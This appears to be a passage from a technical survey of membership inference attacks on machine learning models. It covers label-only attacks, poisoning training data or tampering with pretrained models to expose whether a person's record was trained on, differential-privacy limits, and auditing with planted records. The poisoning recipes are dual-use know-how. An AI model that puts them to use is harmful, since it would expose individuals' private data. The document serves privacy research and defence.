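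### Label-only attacks without poisons

Chaudhari and colleagues left open how a label-only attack could work at low FPRs without poisoning. *OSLO* (2024), which tests each target with a single adversarial query, gave a partial answer. Its attacker also adapts to each target, but by adjusting the size of the change to the picture instead of the amount of poison. The attacker uses some of its own models to compute the change and others to check it, and stops enlarging the change when the checking models' confidence in the right label falls below a threshold. At that point, a model that never trained on the target should mislabel the changed picture.

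Using the same perturbation limit for every image also works poorly when the model returns only labels. On CIFAR-10, *OSLO* with a uniform limit and no checking models had a TPR of 20.1% at an FPR of 13%, or 2.3% at 1.4%. With checking models, its TPR was 9% to 10% at a 1% FPR, even when the attacker's models used a different training algorithm from the victim's.

Poisoning remains much stronger. On ResNet-18 models trained on 25,000 CIFAR-100 images, *Chameleon*, which poisons the training data, reached a TPR of 52.5% at a 1% FPR and 29.6% at 0.1%, compared with 18.9% and 6.7% for *OSLO*, which does not. *OSLO* used only 1,000 non-members, so its figure at 0.1% depends on a single false positive.

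Other attacks also aim to use fewer queries. In *You Only Query Once*, Wu (2024) cut the number of queries from more than 1,000 to one. In *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) move the target step by step towards a plain white image and count the steps until the label changes. They compare this count with those from up to 256 shadow models that were not trained on the target, much as offline LiRA compares confidences. The attack used at most 50 queries per target, after 20,000 initial queries to label the shadow models' training data.

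On three CIFAR-10 networks, the attack's TPR at a 0.1% FPR was between 1.6% and 2.9%, while no earlier method that Li and colleagues tested exceeded 0.34%. These networks were heavily overfitted, with training accuracy 24 to 32 percentage points above test accuracy. On two better-fitted traffic-sign models, the TPR was 0.68% and 0.16%. The attack is also better suited to images than to tabular data, and its TPR on shopping records was only 0.34%. Li and colleagues mention *Chameleon* but did not compare their attack with it.

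An attacker with many targets can copy the victim's model instead. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) trains a substitute on the victim's answers to carefully chosen queries, then runs a boundary-distance attack on the substitute, which can be queried without limit. The attack's accuracy was within about one percentage point of that of the same attack on the original model. It needed roughly as many queries to the victim as an ordinary label-only attack uses on 1% of the training set. But the victims' models were again badly overfitted, with nearly perfect training accuracy and test accuracy of 54% to 66%, and the results are averages over all records.

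Some services return an explanation with each label, which can reveal the input's distance to the decision boundary in one query. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of explanation. One is a simple linear model that imitates the classifier near the input, from which the attacker can compute a distance. The other is a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that would have received a different label, and the size of the change serves as the distance. The attack needs no shadow models and succeeded up to 95% of the time, but to set the cut-off, the attacker must know whether about 30 to 100 records were in the training data.

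Label-only access to a language model means seeing the text it generates but not the probabilities. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks based on perturbing the input, which had worked on fine-tuned models, did no better than guessing on Pythia-6.9B, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51. The paper's explanation is that a model trains on each pretraining text only a few times, so swapping whole words is too crude to detect the slight difference between members and non-members. Its own attack compares each word the model generates with the real next word, and uses an open model to convert their similarity in meaning into an estimated probability. This gave an AUC of 0.64 and a TPR of 4.9% at a 1% FPR, close to the 0.64 and 6.2% of a standard attack that uses the real probabilities.

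## Differential privacy and audits with planted data

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one record can change the model, which also limits the success of every membership attack, active or passive. This protection holds even if the model's owner never notices eight mislabelled pictures in the training set or a tampered starting model.

### From the definition to a cap

A training algorithm M satisfies DP with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every two datasets D₁ and D₀ that differ in one record and every set S of possible models,

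Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness of training. Let D₁ contain the target and let D₀ be the same dataset without it. Any attack, however elaborate, divides the possible models into those for which the attacker answers "member" and those for which the attacker answers "non-member". If S is the first group, then the probability on the left is the TPR and the probability on the right is the FPR, so

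TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Swapping the two datasets gives a second limit, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which is tighter when the first allows a TPR above 100%. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives both limits this way. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) also proves the converse, that an algorithm satisfies DP if every test on every such pair of datasets stays within these limits.

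The table shows what the limits allow when δ is negligible. The last column follows from the first limit, which caps the ratio of TPR to FPR at e^ε.

| ε | e^ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest precision if one candidate in 100 is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 55% | 36% |
| 6 | 403 | 40% | 99.8% | 80% |
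| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 1, the attacker learns almost nothing. At ε = 8, a common choice in research on private training, the guarantee by itself rules out very little. Researchers typically set δ to about 0.00001, a value that matters only to an attacker who wants an FPR almost that small.

### Why the cap survives poisoning

The definition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including pairs that contain poisons. Suppose the attacker plants eight mislabelled copies of a ship photograph. D₀ is then the victim's data plus the eight copies, and D₁ is D₀ plus the original photograph. These still differ in one record, so the same cap applies with the same ε, however many poisons the attacker adds. Poisoning can bring the attack closer to the cap but not past it.

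Other kinds of interference fail for similar reasons. Altering the query only changes how the attacker sorts models into the two groups, and the inequality holds for every way of sorting them. Tampering with the starting weights does not help either. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) points out that the privacy analysis of DP-SGD, the standard training method, holds for any starting model. However, the starting model must not have learned from the private records.

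DP-SGD changes ordinary training in two ways. At each step, the trainer:

1. computes the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch;
2. shrinks any gradient v that is longer than a fixed length b, replacing it with v · min(1, b/‖v‖);
3. averages the results, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to b, and updates the model.

Mislabelled copies of a record work by making the record's own gradient large. Clipping cuts that gradient back to length b, and the noise hides much of what is left. The privacy analysis adds up the leakage over all the steps to get ε. It assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step and may even choose the gradients that the inserted record contributes. It therefore also covers a dishonest participant in federated learning, provided that someone honest clips the gradients and adds the noise.

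Differential privacy's cap on membership inference is looser when the two datasets being compared differ in more than one record. If a person's record appears k times, the guarantee for that person weakens from ε to kε, and δ also grows. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues trained their tampered language models on each personal record ten times. An ε of 1 per record would have become 10 per person, which is too large to give a useful cap.

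Correlated records cause a similar problem. Suppose a hospital that holds one patient's scan usually holds scans of the patient's relatives too. The attacker then compares datasets that differ by a whole family's records, and the guarantee for one record does not cover that comparison. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) found that attacks did significantly better on dependent records than on independent ones, and that the DP limit on membership inference no longer applied.

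### Running the inequality backwards

The inequality can also be used to measure leakage. Ignoring δ and sampling error, an attack with a given TPR and FPR shows that

ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR)

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, the passive attack had a TPR of 7% at a 0.1% FPR. The ratio of TPR to FPR is 70, so ε is at least ln 70 ≈ 4.2. With eight mislabelled copies of each target, the TPR was 59% at the same FPR, so ε is at least ln 590 ≈ 6.4. Both bounds are correct, because the models were trained without DP and their true ε is infinite. An owner who ran only the passive test and treated 4.2 as an estimate of ε might conclude that the training procedure leaks about as much as DP with an ε of 4 would allow, when an attacker with eight poisons per target can find eight times as many members at the same FPR.

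The contrast is greater with label-only access. On CIFAR-10, the boundary-distance attack had a TPR of 0.08% at a 0.1% FPR, which gives no evidence of leakage. *Chameleon* reached 8.3% with adaptive poisoning, which implies that ε is at least 4.4.

The lower bound on ε also depends on where the attacker sets the cut-off. The same passive attack on CIFAR-10 had a 24% FPR when its TPR was 50%, which implies a bound of only 0.7. Because the bound depends on the attack as well as the model, a small one may only mean that the attack was weak.

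### Capping the loss of each record

Full DP training is slow because it needs a separate gradient for every record. Tramèr and colleagues tried a faster defence that scales any record's loss above a limit C down to C. For example, if the model gives a record's correct label a confidence of 0.02, the loss is 3.9, so setting C = 1 shrinks the record's gradient by about three-quarters.

This setting weakened the targeted attack but not the poisoning of half the training data. A single mislabelled copy still helped the attacker a little, and the passive attack was only slightly less successful than before. Poisoning half the data probably still works because, without exact copies, few of the victim's records have losses high enough for the cap to matter.

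A much tighter limit, C = 0.001, reduced the passive attack almost to chance. Poisoning then raised the TPR at low FPRs by up to three times, from this very low level. Test accuracy fell from 91% to 87%, a 45% increase in errors. When the attacker controlled half of the data, tight limits also made the model lose much of its accuracy. Capping losses adds no noise, so it gives no privacy guarantee, and a better attack might still succeed.

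### Training with noise against optimised queries and adaptive poisons

Wen and colleagues tested optimised queries on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with clipped gradients. Without clipping, LiRA's TPR at a 1% FPR was 17.1%, and optimised queries raised it to 19.3%. With clipping but no noise, the figures were 9.4% and 9.9%. Adding enough noise for an ε of 100 cut them to 1.2% and 1.8%, but test accuracy fell from 88% to 44%. In the offline version, optimised queries gave no gain at an ε of 100, and at an ε of 10 the attack was close to guessing.

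Chaudhari and colleagues ran *Chameleon* against CIFAR-10 models trained at several levels of ε, with δ at 0.00001.

| ε | Test accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 84.3% | 22.6% | 42.9% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 57.6% | 6.1% | 26.7% | 0.62 |
| 50 | 56.8% | 0% | 21.1% | 0.59 |
| 16 | 56.4% | 0% | 14.2% | 0.56 |
| 8 | 54.8% | 0% | 12.6% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 49.4% | 0% | 11.1% | 0.52 |

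The zeros are worse than blind guessing and probably come from ties. The attack's score is a share of 64 answers, so it can take few values. If more than 1% of non-members have the best score, no cut-off that flags any records gives an FPR as low as 1%.

In both experiments, the attacks failed at values of ε too large for the DP guarantee to rule out their success. At an ε of 100, e^ε is about 10⁴³, so DP permits a perfect attack. Even at an ε of 4, DP permits a true positive rate of up to 55% at a 1% FPR, far above anything *Chameleon* achieved. Noise clearly makes these attacks harder, but the results do not show that an ε of 50 is safe against a better attack.

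Most of the accuracy loss occurred while ε was still too large to give a useful guarantee. Accuracy dropped by 27 points between ordinary training and an ε of 100, then by only 8 more between an ε of 100 and an ε of 4. Chaudhari and colleagues had also replaced one kind of normalisation layer and left out the usual image flips and crops, as earlier work on private training had done, so the noise alone may not explain the first drop.

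### Three defences against the class attack

Chen and colleagues tested early stopping, L2 regularisation (which penalises large weights) and DP-SGD with an ε of about 3 as defences against their class attack on CIFAR-10. For early stopping, they ended training once the loss on held-out pictures had not improved for three epochs. The table shows their results averaged over five feature extractors.

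| Defence | AUC, no poisons | AUC, dirty-label | AUC, clean-label | TPR at 1% FPR, dirty-label | Test accuracy, no poisons | Test accuracy, dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 5.1% | 79% | 76% |
| Early stopping | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.2% | 72% | 79% |
| L2 regularisation | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.2% | 76% | 75% |
| DP-SGD | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.2% | 67% | 69% |

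All three defences removed nearly all of the poisons' effect, and Chen and colleagues judged regularisation the best compromise between privacy and accuracy. Each defence discourages the memorising that the class attack relies on. In the early-stopping row, adding poisons raised accuracy by seven points, which is unexpected. The clean models may have stopped training too soon.

These results probably overstate how well regularisation and early stopping work as defences, because the attacker again had no shadow models and a stronger one might have found more. Weight decay, a close relative of L2 regularisation, did not stop the attack in which Tramèr and colleagues planted mislabelled copies. Chen and colleagues used a strong penalty on a small classifier, which may explain the difference, but neither regularisation nor early stopping guarantees protection against other attacks.

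The calculated ε for the DP-SGD models was 3.25 without poisons and 3.10 with them. It was lower with poisons because they made the dataset larger, so each record took part in a smaller share of the training steps.

### What private training costs in 2025 and 2026

The accuracies of 44% and 49% overstate the accuracy lost to DP today. According to *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026), the best DP-SGD results on CIFAR-10 without pretraining still date from 2022 and range from 56.4% at an ε of 1 to 81.4% at the loosest setting in its comparison. The model at an ε of 1 is therefore better protected and more accurate than the *Chameleon* model at an ε of 4. Part of the difference may come from the data, since Chaudhari and colleagues trained on only half of CIFAR-10, and the same noise reduces accuracy more when there are fewer training records.

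The paper's method reaches 82.96% at an ε of 1, but it protects only the pictures, not their labels. The cap on membership inference applies only when the whole record is protected, so it does not hold under this weaker guarantee. This matters for mislabelled copies, which work by creating a conflict between labels.

On ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, private training remains far less accurate than ordinary training. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) reports 32.4% accuracy for DP-SGD at an ε of 8 and 39.2% for the best method. The accuracy loss is much smaller when training starts from a public model. Private fine-tuning of a small network pretrained on ImageNet without DP reached 92.3% to 93.8% on CIFAR-10 at the same ε, compared with 97.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The guarantee then covers the fine-tuning records but not the pretraining data.

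Progress on CIFAR-10 may carry over poorly to hospital data. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) found that several successful techniques do not work on every dataset and network, and that gains on standard benchmarks do not transfer to medical images, where membership is often most sensitive.

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas that predict a language model's performance from the compute and privacy level its developer chooses. Google used such laws to plan VaultGemma. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the model as the largest open-weight language model trained with DP from the start. Tests detected no memorised training text, but the model still performs worse than those trained without DP.

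### Planting records to measure ε

A privacy audit compares the upper limit on ε given by a proof with the lower limit given by an attack, using the inversion above. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, the proof or the code is wrong. If the two are close, nobody can prove a much better guarantee for the same algorithm. To make the lower limit as high as possible, the auditor plants a record designed to be easy to detect and tests whether the model reveals it.

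Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, were the first to use data poisoning for such audits. They found that ordinary backdoor images make poor test records because they influence a model through large gradients, which DP-SGD clips. With a standard backdoor on images of clothing, they measured an ε of at most 0.11, even when they clipped gradients but added no noise.

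Their own planted record has a gradient that is easy to distinguish, even if it is not large. The auditor:

1. finds the direction in which the real training records vary least;
2. builds a record that points in this direction and is about as long as a real record;
3. gives it the label that a model considers least likely;
4. trains 500 models with k copies of the record and 500 without, and uses them to choose a cut-off;
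5. trains as many models again and counts how often each kind exceeds the cut-off.

Other records hardly push the model in the chosen direction, so even a small push from the planted copies is detectable. If p₁ is the share of models above the cut-off when the copies are present and p₀ is the share when they are absent, the lower limit on ε is ln(p₁/p₀)/k. Dividing by k accounts for the k records by which the two datasets differ.

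The auditor must also allow for chance by replacing p₁ with its lowest plausible value given the counts, and p₀ with its highest. As a result, with 500 trials of each kind and 99% confidence, even an attack that makes no errors shows only that ε is at least 4.54.

On shopping records, with a proven ε of 4, the planted records showed an ε of at least 0.46, whereas an ordinary membership test showed 0.04. The proven ε was therefore 8.7 times the best lower limit. Jagielski and colleagues also found that the lower limit depended on the models' starting weights. On the clothing pictures, where the proven ε was 4 regardless of the starting weights, the best lower limit was 0.89 when every model started from the same known weights, 0.54 when the weights were random in the usual way, and 0.18 when they varied twice as much.

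### How much power the auditor needs

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) asked which of the powers that the proof grants an attacker matter. They built six attackers, each stronger than the last, and trained 1,000 models for most experiments. The table gives their reported results for five of the attackers.

| What the attacker adds | What the attacker sees | Proven ε | Measured lower limit |
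|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary record | Final model | 4 (CIFAR-10) | 0.31 |
| A record optimised on shadow models | Model after every step | 2 (shopping records) | 0.25 |
| A newly optimised record at every step | Model after every step | 2 (shopping records) | 0.37 |
| A gradient chosen directly | Model after every step | 1 | 0.3 |
| A gradient chosen directly, with the rest of the dataset also chosen | Model after every step | 4 | 3.6 |

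In the first row, the attack had a TPR of 1.7% and an FPR of 0.2%, which would suggest an ε of 2.1. Allowing for sampling error reduced this to 0.31.

An attacker who can choose a gradient uses it to insert a watermark into the model. The attacker finds the parameters that moved least early in training and chooses a gradient that pushes them alternately up and down. The gradient's norm equals the clipping threshold, so clipping removes nothing. The strongest attacker also suppresses the influence of the other records by filling the dataset with records that the starting model already labels correctly and setting the learning rate to zero. Only the noise then hides the watermark, and the measured ε of 3.6 is close to the proven bound of 4.

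Nobody would train a real model this way, but the DP guarantee applies even then, so the experiment shows that the proven bound is nearly tight in the worst case. For an attacker who sees only the final model and cannot modify gradients, Nasr and colleagues found a large gap between the measured leakage and the proven bound, and they noted that stronger attacks might narrow it.

Later audits narrowed the gap between the proven ε and the ε measured by attacks. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) nearly matched the proven ε on natural datasets, as long as the auditor saw every update, and needed two training runs instead of thousands. It also found bugs in private training code that earlier audits had missed. Annamalai and De Cristofaro gave the auditor only the finished model but let it design the starting weights. At a proven ε of 10, they measured an ε of at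 least 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 training records, and at least 6.48 and 4.96, respectively, with the full datasets.

These results matter to anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model with DP. A tampered starting model cannot break the guarantee, but it can bring actual leakage much closer to the guaranteed limit. Owners who accept a large ε may be counting on leakage staying well below that limit.

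### Optimised records in a single training run

Training hundreds of models for an audit is impractical when the network is large. An auditor can instead train one model, using a coin toss to decide whether to include each of many planted records, and then guess which ones it trained on. If δ is negligible, DP limits the chance of a correct guess to e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4. An auditor who gets 90 of 100 guesses right has evidence, before allowing for chance, that ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2.

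How much an audit detects depends on which records are planted. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimises the records by computing how changing each one would alter the outcome of the full training run. In some cases this raised the measured lower limits on privacy loss for private image classifiers several times over. Records optimised on a small network trained without DP also worked on larger networks trained with DP-SGD, so the optimisation can take little compute.

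Records planted together can interfere with one another, making each one harder to detect. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) optimise each record to be detectable while disturbing the others as little as possible. Their method favours records whose internal representations in the network point in unrelated directions, so that training on one barely affects the model's response to the others.

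Planted records that resemble real data remain less reliable for auditing. *Beyond Membership* (2025) compared them with gradients that the auditor builds directly and keeps near the clipping limit throughout training. Results for the natural-looking records changed with the learning rate and got worse as training went on, so an audit that uses them can understate leakage.

To audit fine-tuned language models, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) plants text in a collection of Enron emails and varies how often each planted record appears. It generates records to which a language model assigns moderately low probability, because such text worked well in earlier audit experiments. Another design joins two tokens that each occur only once in the data and never side by side.

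### The planted record and other people's records

Audits and poisoning attacks can both add unusual records to a training set, but they test for different records. In an audit, the two datasets differ in the planted record, which needs no protection, and the auditor measures how easily its presence can be detected. In the attack of Tramèr and colleagues, both datasets contain the poisons and differ in another person's ordinary photograph, so the attack leaks information about that person.

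Jagielski and colleagues had to divide their lower limit on ε by the number of planted copies, but Tramèr and colleagues do not, because all eight of their copies are present whether or not the target is in the training set. Their 59% TPR therefore supports the full lower limit of 6.4.

For a model with a proven ε, the proof covers both cases. Most models have no such proof, and their owners may audit them by planting typical records, which may turn out to be hard to detect. Tramèr and colleagues warn that this can underestimate the risk, because a few poisons can turn a typical record into an outlier. They suggest that an audit with worst-case records may better reflect the privacy of most users. A more direct test would choose ordinary records as targets and plant mislabelled copies of them in the training data of both IN and OUT models. Because DP covers every dataset, the result would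 still be a valid lower bound on ε, and it would measure the leakage of records like those real people contribute.

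## Why privacy evaluations usually leave out active attackers

When a model has no differential privacy guarantee, its owner can measure leakage only by attacking it, and the attack is nearly always passive. Nasr and colleagues noted in 2018 that inference attacks mostly observe a model without changing how it learns. Most evaluations published in 2025 and 2026 still use passive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues found in 2022 that poisoning improves membership inference by one to two orders of magnitude.

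### How current evaluations define the attacker

Most evaluators define the attack in a way that excludes poisoning, though few argue against testing for it. In the game that Du and colleagues use, the challenger draws a training set, trains the model, gives the attacker query access and then names the records to test, so the attacker cannot act before training ends. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same game for an attack that needs less computation, which trains shadow models to copy the target model's answers.

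Jebreel and Sánchez wanted a strong but realistic attacker. Their attacker can train 256 shadow models on data like the victim's and knows roughly which architecture and settings the victim used, but cannot tune the cut-off on the victim's own records. They describe this as a "conservative upper bound" on what a strong attacker can learn from a well-trained model's outputs. Their attacker cannot add records to the victim's data, so the bound does not cover attackers who can.

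*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* distinguishes auditors from attackers. An auditor knows which records are members and can use that knowledge to find the best settings for each attack, while an attacker has to choose the settings using shadow models. Both can only query the finished model. The framework includes mislabelled training data, but only as an accidental flaw in datasets.

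Privacy evaluations of language models also usually leave out active attackers. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on datasets about a thousand times larger than those in earlier studies. LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. Leakage at this scale therefore depends a good deal on how training treats each record, which is what an active attacker tries to influence. The experiments do not measure how much such an attacker would gain.

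Overviews of the field also treat poisoning and membership inference as separate attacks. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, describes poisoning as a way to manipulate a model's behaviour and lists membership inference separately. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks by goal, with poisoning lowering a model's performance and membership inference breaching confidentiality using only queries. Poisoning a model to infer membership fits neither category, and an evaluator who tests the listed attacks one at a time will not test the combination.

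It is rarer for a paper to exclude active attackers explicitly and give a reason. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) considered letting the attacker choose the whole dataset as well as the target, as audits of differential privacy often do. They decided against it because developers adopt defences without formal guarantees on the premise that "such worst-case scenarios are unrealistic in practice". Tramèr also led the 2022 work on poisoning, so the choice was deliberate. But their reason applies to an attacker who chooses the entire dataset. An attacker who adds eight pictures to 25,000 is far weaker, and Aerni and colleagues do not explain why defences should not be tested against that attacker.

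The rest of their argument points towards active tests. They measured the exposure of each CIFAR-10 picture separately, using 20,000 models. At a 0.1% FPR, the TPR was 99.9% for the most exposed picture and about 4% for the dataset as a whole. To show how an average can hide a breach, they invented a sham defence that outputs 1 if one particular person's record was in the training data and 0 if it was not. This exposes that person completely. Yet an attack measured over a whole dataset D would satisfy

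TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

so with 50,000 records it would beat blind guessing by at most 0.002 percentage points. Someone who plants mislabelled copies of one record does something similar to a real model, except that the attacker picks the person.

Aerni and colleagues recommend measuring privacy for the most vulnerable records instead of the average. To avoid training thousands of models, they plant 500 records that imitate the most vulnerable ones, usually mislabelled pictures, and train 64 models. This probably comes close to testing against an active attacker, because poisoning makes an ordinary record look mislabelled.

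A defence might pass an evaluation without active attackers and still fail against poisons. SELENA, for example, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate, on each record, only the models that never saw it. If an attacker plants a copy of the target, some of the models that never saw the copy will have trained on the original. The final model would learn their answers, which depend on whether the original was in the data.

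### Who can get records into the training data

A poisoner must be able to add records before training starts, and most organisations do not give outsiders access to their datasets. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can access.

| What respondents reported about their system | Share |
|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot access the training data | 71.6% |
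| The training data is public | 6.6% |
| Outsiders can send inputs and see the outputs, as membership inference requires | 37.3% |
| The developers fine-tune a model that someone else made | 48.1% |
| The developers use no third-party model | 24.3% |

An organisation can restrict access to a dataset that it collected from open sources, so the first row supports leaving poisoning out less than it seems to. Among respondents whose data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% used some, and about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources. An attacker can poison such data by putting a page where a company's software will collect it, without access to the company's files.

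The second row matters less than it seems to, because anyone can look up whether a record is in a public training set. The survey had no question about attackers who can add records but can't read the rest, which is the case that matters here. Grosse and colleagues also note that nobody knows what quality checks companies apply to the public data they collect.

Critics say poisoning research assumes attackers can alter more training data than is realistic. Of the 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, which few respondents' data sources would have allowed. The criticism applies to attacks on a whole class or on another party's entire dataset, which need a share that large, but not to an attack on one record, which needs well under 0.1% of the data.

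The fine-tuning figure further weakens the access objection. Wen and colleagues describe tampering with a pretrained model as a weaker threat model than poisoning the data, because the attacker loses all control once the victim downloads the model. Nearly half of the respondents fine-tuned pretrained models, which would expose them to such an attacker.

Query limits also favour the poisoner. Of the respondents, 15.6% allowed fewer than 100 queries and 15.5% set no limit. A limit just under 100 would stop the passive label-only attack that searches for the decision boundary, but not *Chameleon* or an attacker who plants mislabelled copies and can see confidence scores.

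The survey's sample is small, and three-quarters of the companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America. The answers are more than three years old, and many respondents skipped questions. The survey therefore gives only a rough idea of how common each kind of access is. Grosse and colleagues also do not report how many systems combine open sources with open queries.

Some training data is open to outsiders by design. Mangaokar and colleagues note that anyone can edit Wikipedia or post on Reddit, and that an honest developer who scrapes the web will collect whatever they wrote. A company that asks the public for questions and answers to fine-tune a chatbot receives records directly from strangers. When organisations train a model together, each supplies data. Bai and colleagues observe that active attacks are easier in federated learning than in ordinary training because any participant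 can change its data or its copy of the parameters.

If a hospital trains only on scans from its own machines, an outsider would have to corrupt its staff or its record system to poison the data, and someone who could do that would probably just read the patient list. The access objection is therefore sound for the hospital's own data, but it does not cover a starting model that the hospital downloaded.

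### Choosing the target and passing review

An attacker who plants copies must know the target before the victim trains, which is a real restriction. But the full version of LiRA has a comparable requirement, since the attacker must train shadow models that contain the target. Du, Chen and colleagues report that several recent studies consider this unrealistic, because every new batch of targets needs new shadow models. In *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, Du and colleagues defend the same setting for audits, which aim to measure worst-case leakage. Evaluators who accept that defence have little reason to reject an attacker who knows the target somewhat earlier.

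The restriction also suits some attackers. A private investigator, an employer or an estranged relative starts with a particular person and may be willing to wait. *Chameleon* can cover hundreds of targets in one training run, so the attacker can also prepare a list. Attackers who mislabel a whole class, or publish a model already partly trained on the victim's subject, do not need to name anyone in advance. An evaluator simulating the attack can choose any targets.

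A better objection is that a review of the training data should catch the poisoning, since a search for duplicates should find eight identical photographs. But careful review can miss a lot, as CIFAR-10, the dataset in most of these experiments, shows. Among its most exposed pictures, Aerni and colleagues found people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land. The dataset's makers supplied these labels, and thousands of researchers have since trained models on them.

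Attackers can also make their poisons harder for a reviewer to spot. *Chameleon* plants far fewer copies per target, and clean-label poisons are correctly labeled. Text has no label to check, and the filters Furukawa and Oprea tried missed most of their planted questions.

The owner can test a filter by planting the poisons, running the usual cleaning steps and then training. If the filter removes the poisons, the active attack's result will match the passive attack's, giving the owner evidence that the filter works.

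### Finished models, compute and baselines

Nobody can poison a model after its training ends. An evaluator judging one finished model might reasonably argue that a poisoned version is a different model, and that the poisoned version's leakage is irrelevant.

But the finished model may already contain poisons. Its owner can test for this because they have the actual training data. If the owner trains shadow models on random halves of that data, the halves will include any poisons, and a target with eight planted copies will have about four in each. Measuring every record separately should then show that one ordinary-looking record is unusually exposed. An outside auditor who trains shadow models on similar data from elsewhere won't have the poisons, so LiRA may find fewer members than it would in a clean model.

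Many organisations also retrain their models as new data arrives. An attacker who studies this year's version can add records to the training data for next year's, which may never be evaluated. The objection fails altogether for evaluations of a training method or a defence, because their conclusions are about models that nobody has trained yet.

Compute is a more practical obstacle. An active test needs the same poisons in the IN and OUT models, so the evaluator cannot reuse shadow models trained on clean data. Du, Chen and colleagues put the time for one LiRA run on CIFAR-10, with 256 shadow models, at about six days on a modern graphics card. At that rate, 64 poisoned models would take about a day and a half. Language models need much more compute. Hayes and colleagues used 128 models for every configuration they attacked, and each kind of poison would need another 128.

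The passive and active tests can share one set of models, though. On CIFAR-10, poisons aimed at some records did not change the average leakage of others. An evaluator already planning to train shadow models could plant copies of 50 records and use the rest for the passive measurement. With 64 models, this gives about 1,600 guesses on non-members among the targets, which is enough to measure a TPR at a 1% FPR but not at 0.1%. The method is riskier for text, where tampering with the starting weights exposed records the attacker had not targeted.

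Hayes and colleagues found that going from 128 to 256 models raised LiRA's AUC by only 0.2%. A tester with a large budget would probably learn more from 128 poisoned models than from another 128 clean ones.

Optimised queries are a separate case, because the standard game already allows the attacker to send any input. Evaluators mostly leave them out because they take too long. On MNIST, once the shadow models were ready, Du and colleagues needed about 10 seconds to run LiRA's queries and more than 400,000 seconds (over four and a half days) for optimised queries. Du, Chen and colleagues reported 5 minutes for LiRA's queries and 14 hours for optimised ones. Their optimised attack spent longer on queries than on training its shadow models, which took roughly nine hours, whereas LiRA spent nearly all its time on training. Including training, the optimised attack took 22 hours and LiRA took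 14. On CIFAR-10, the totals were 182 and 142 hours.

An evaluator loses little information by leaving out optimised queries. Du and colleagues compared them with LiRA at a 0.1% FPR on four image datasets, in the setting where the attacker trains no IN models. Optimised queries did better on one dataset, worse on another and about the same on the other two. Leaving out mislabelled copies, however, can hide most of the leakage that an attacker could obtain.

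Evaluators also want every attack to face the same conditions. *A Full-Pipeline Framework* shows that comparisons are unfair when only one method knows the true membership labels, and it adapts each attack to run both with and without them. Adding poisons to only one attack would be just as unfair, but a third mode could test every attack against a model trained with the same poisons. Nobody knows which poisons are best, so a benchmark would have to use a particular recipe, such as eight mislabelled copies, and would measure only the leakage from that recipe.

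Passive tests also depend on strong assumptions. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) notes that LiRA needs a substantial number of shadow models and detailed knowledge of how the victim model was trained, including its architecture. For some targets, an attacker who plants 16 mislabelled copies of the target needs no shadow models and can use a single cut-off for all examples. It is odd to call that attacker unrealistic while assuming that a passive attacker has 256 trained networks.

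### Membership tests as evidence

People also use membership tests to settle disputes. An author may offer a test result as proof that a company trained on their novel, or a company may offer one to show an auditor that its data included a minority group. Someone who interferes with these tests may want them to give a wrong answer.

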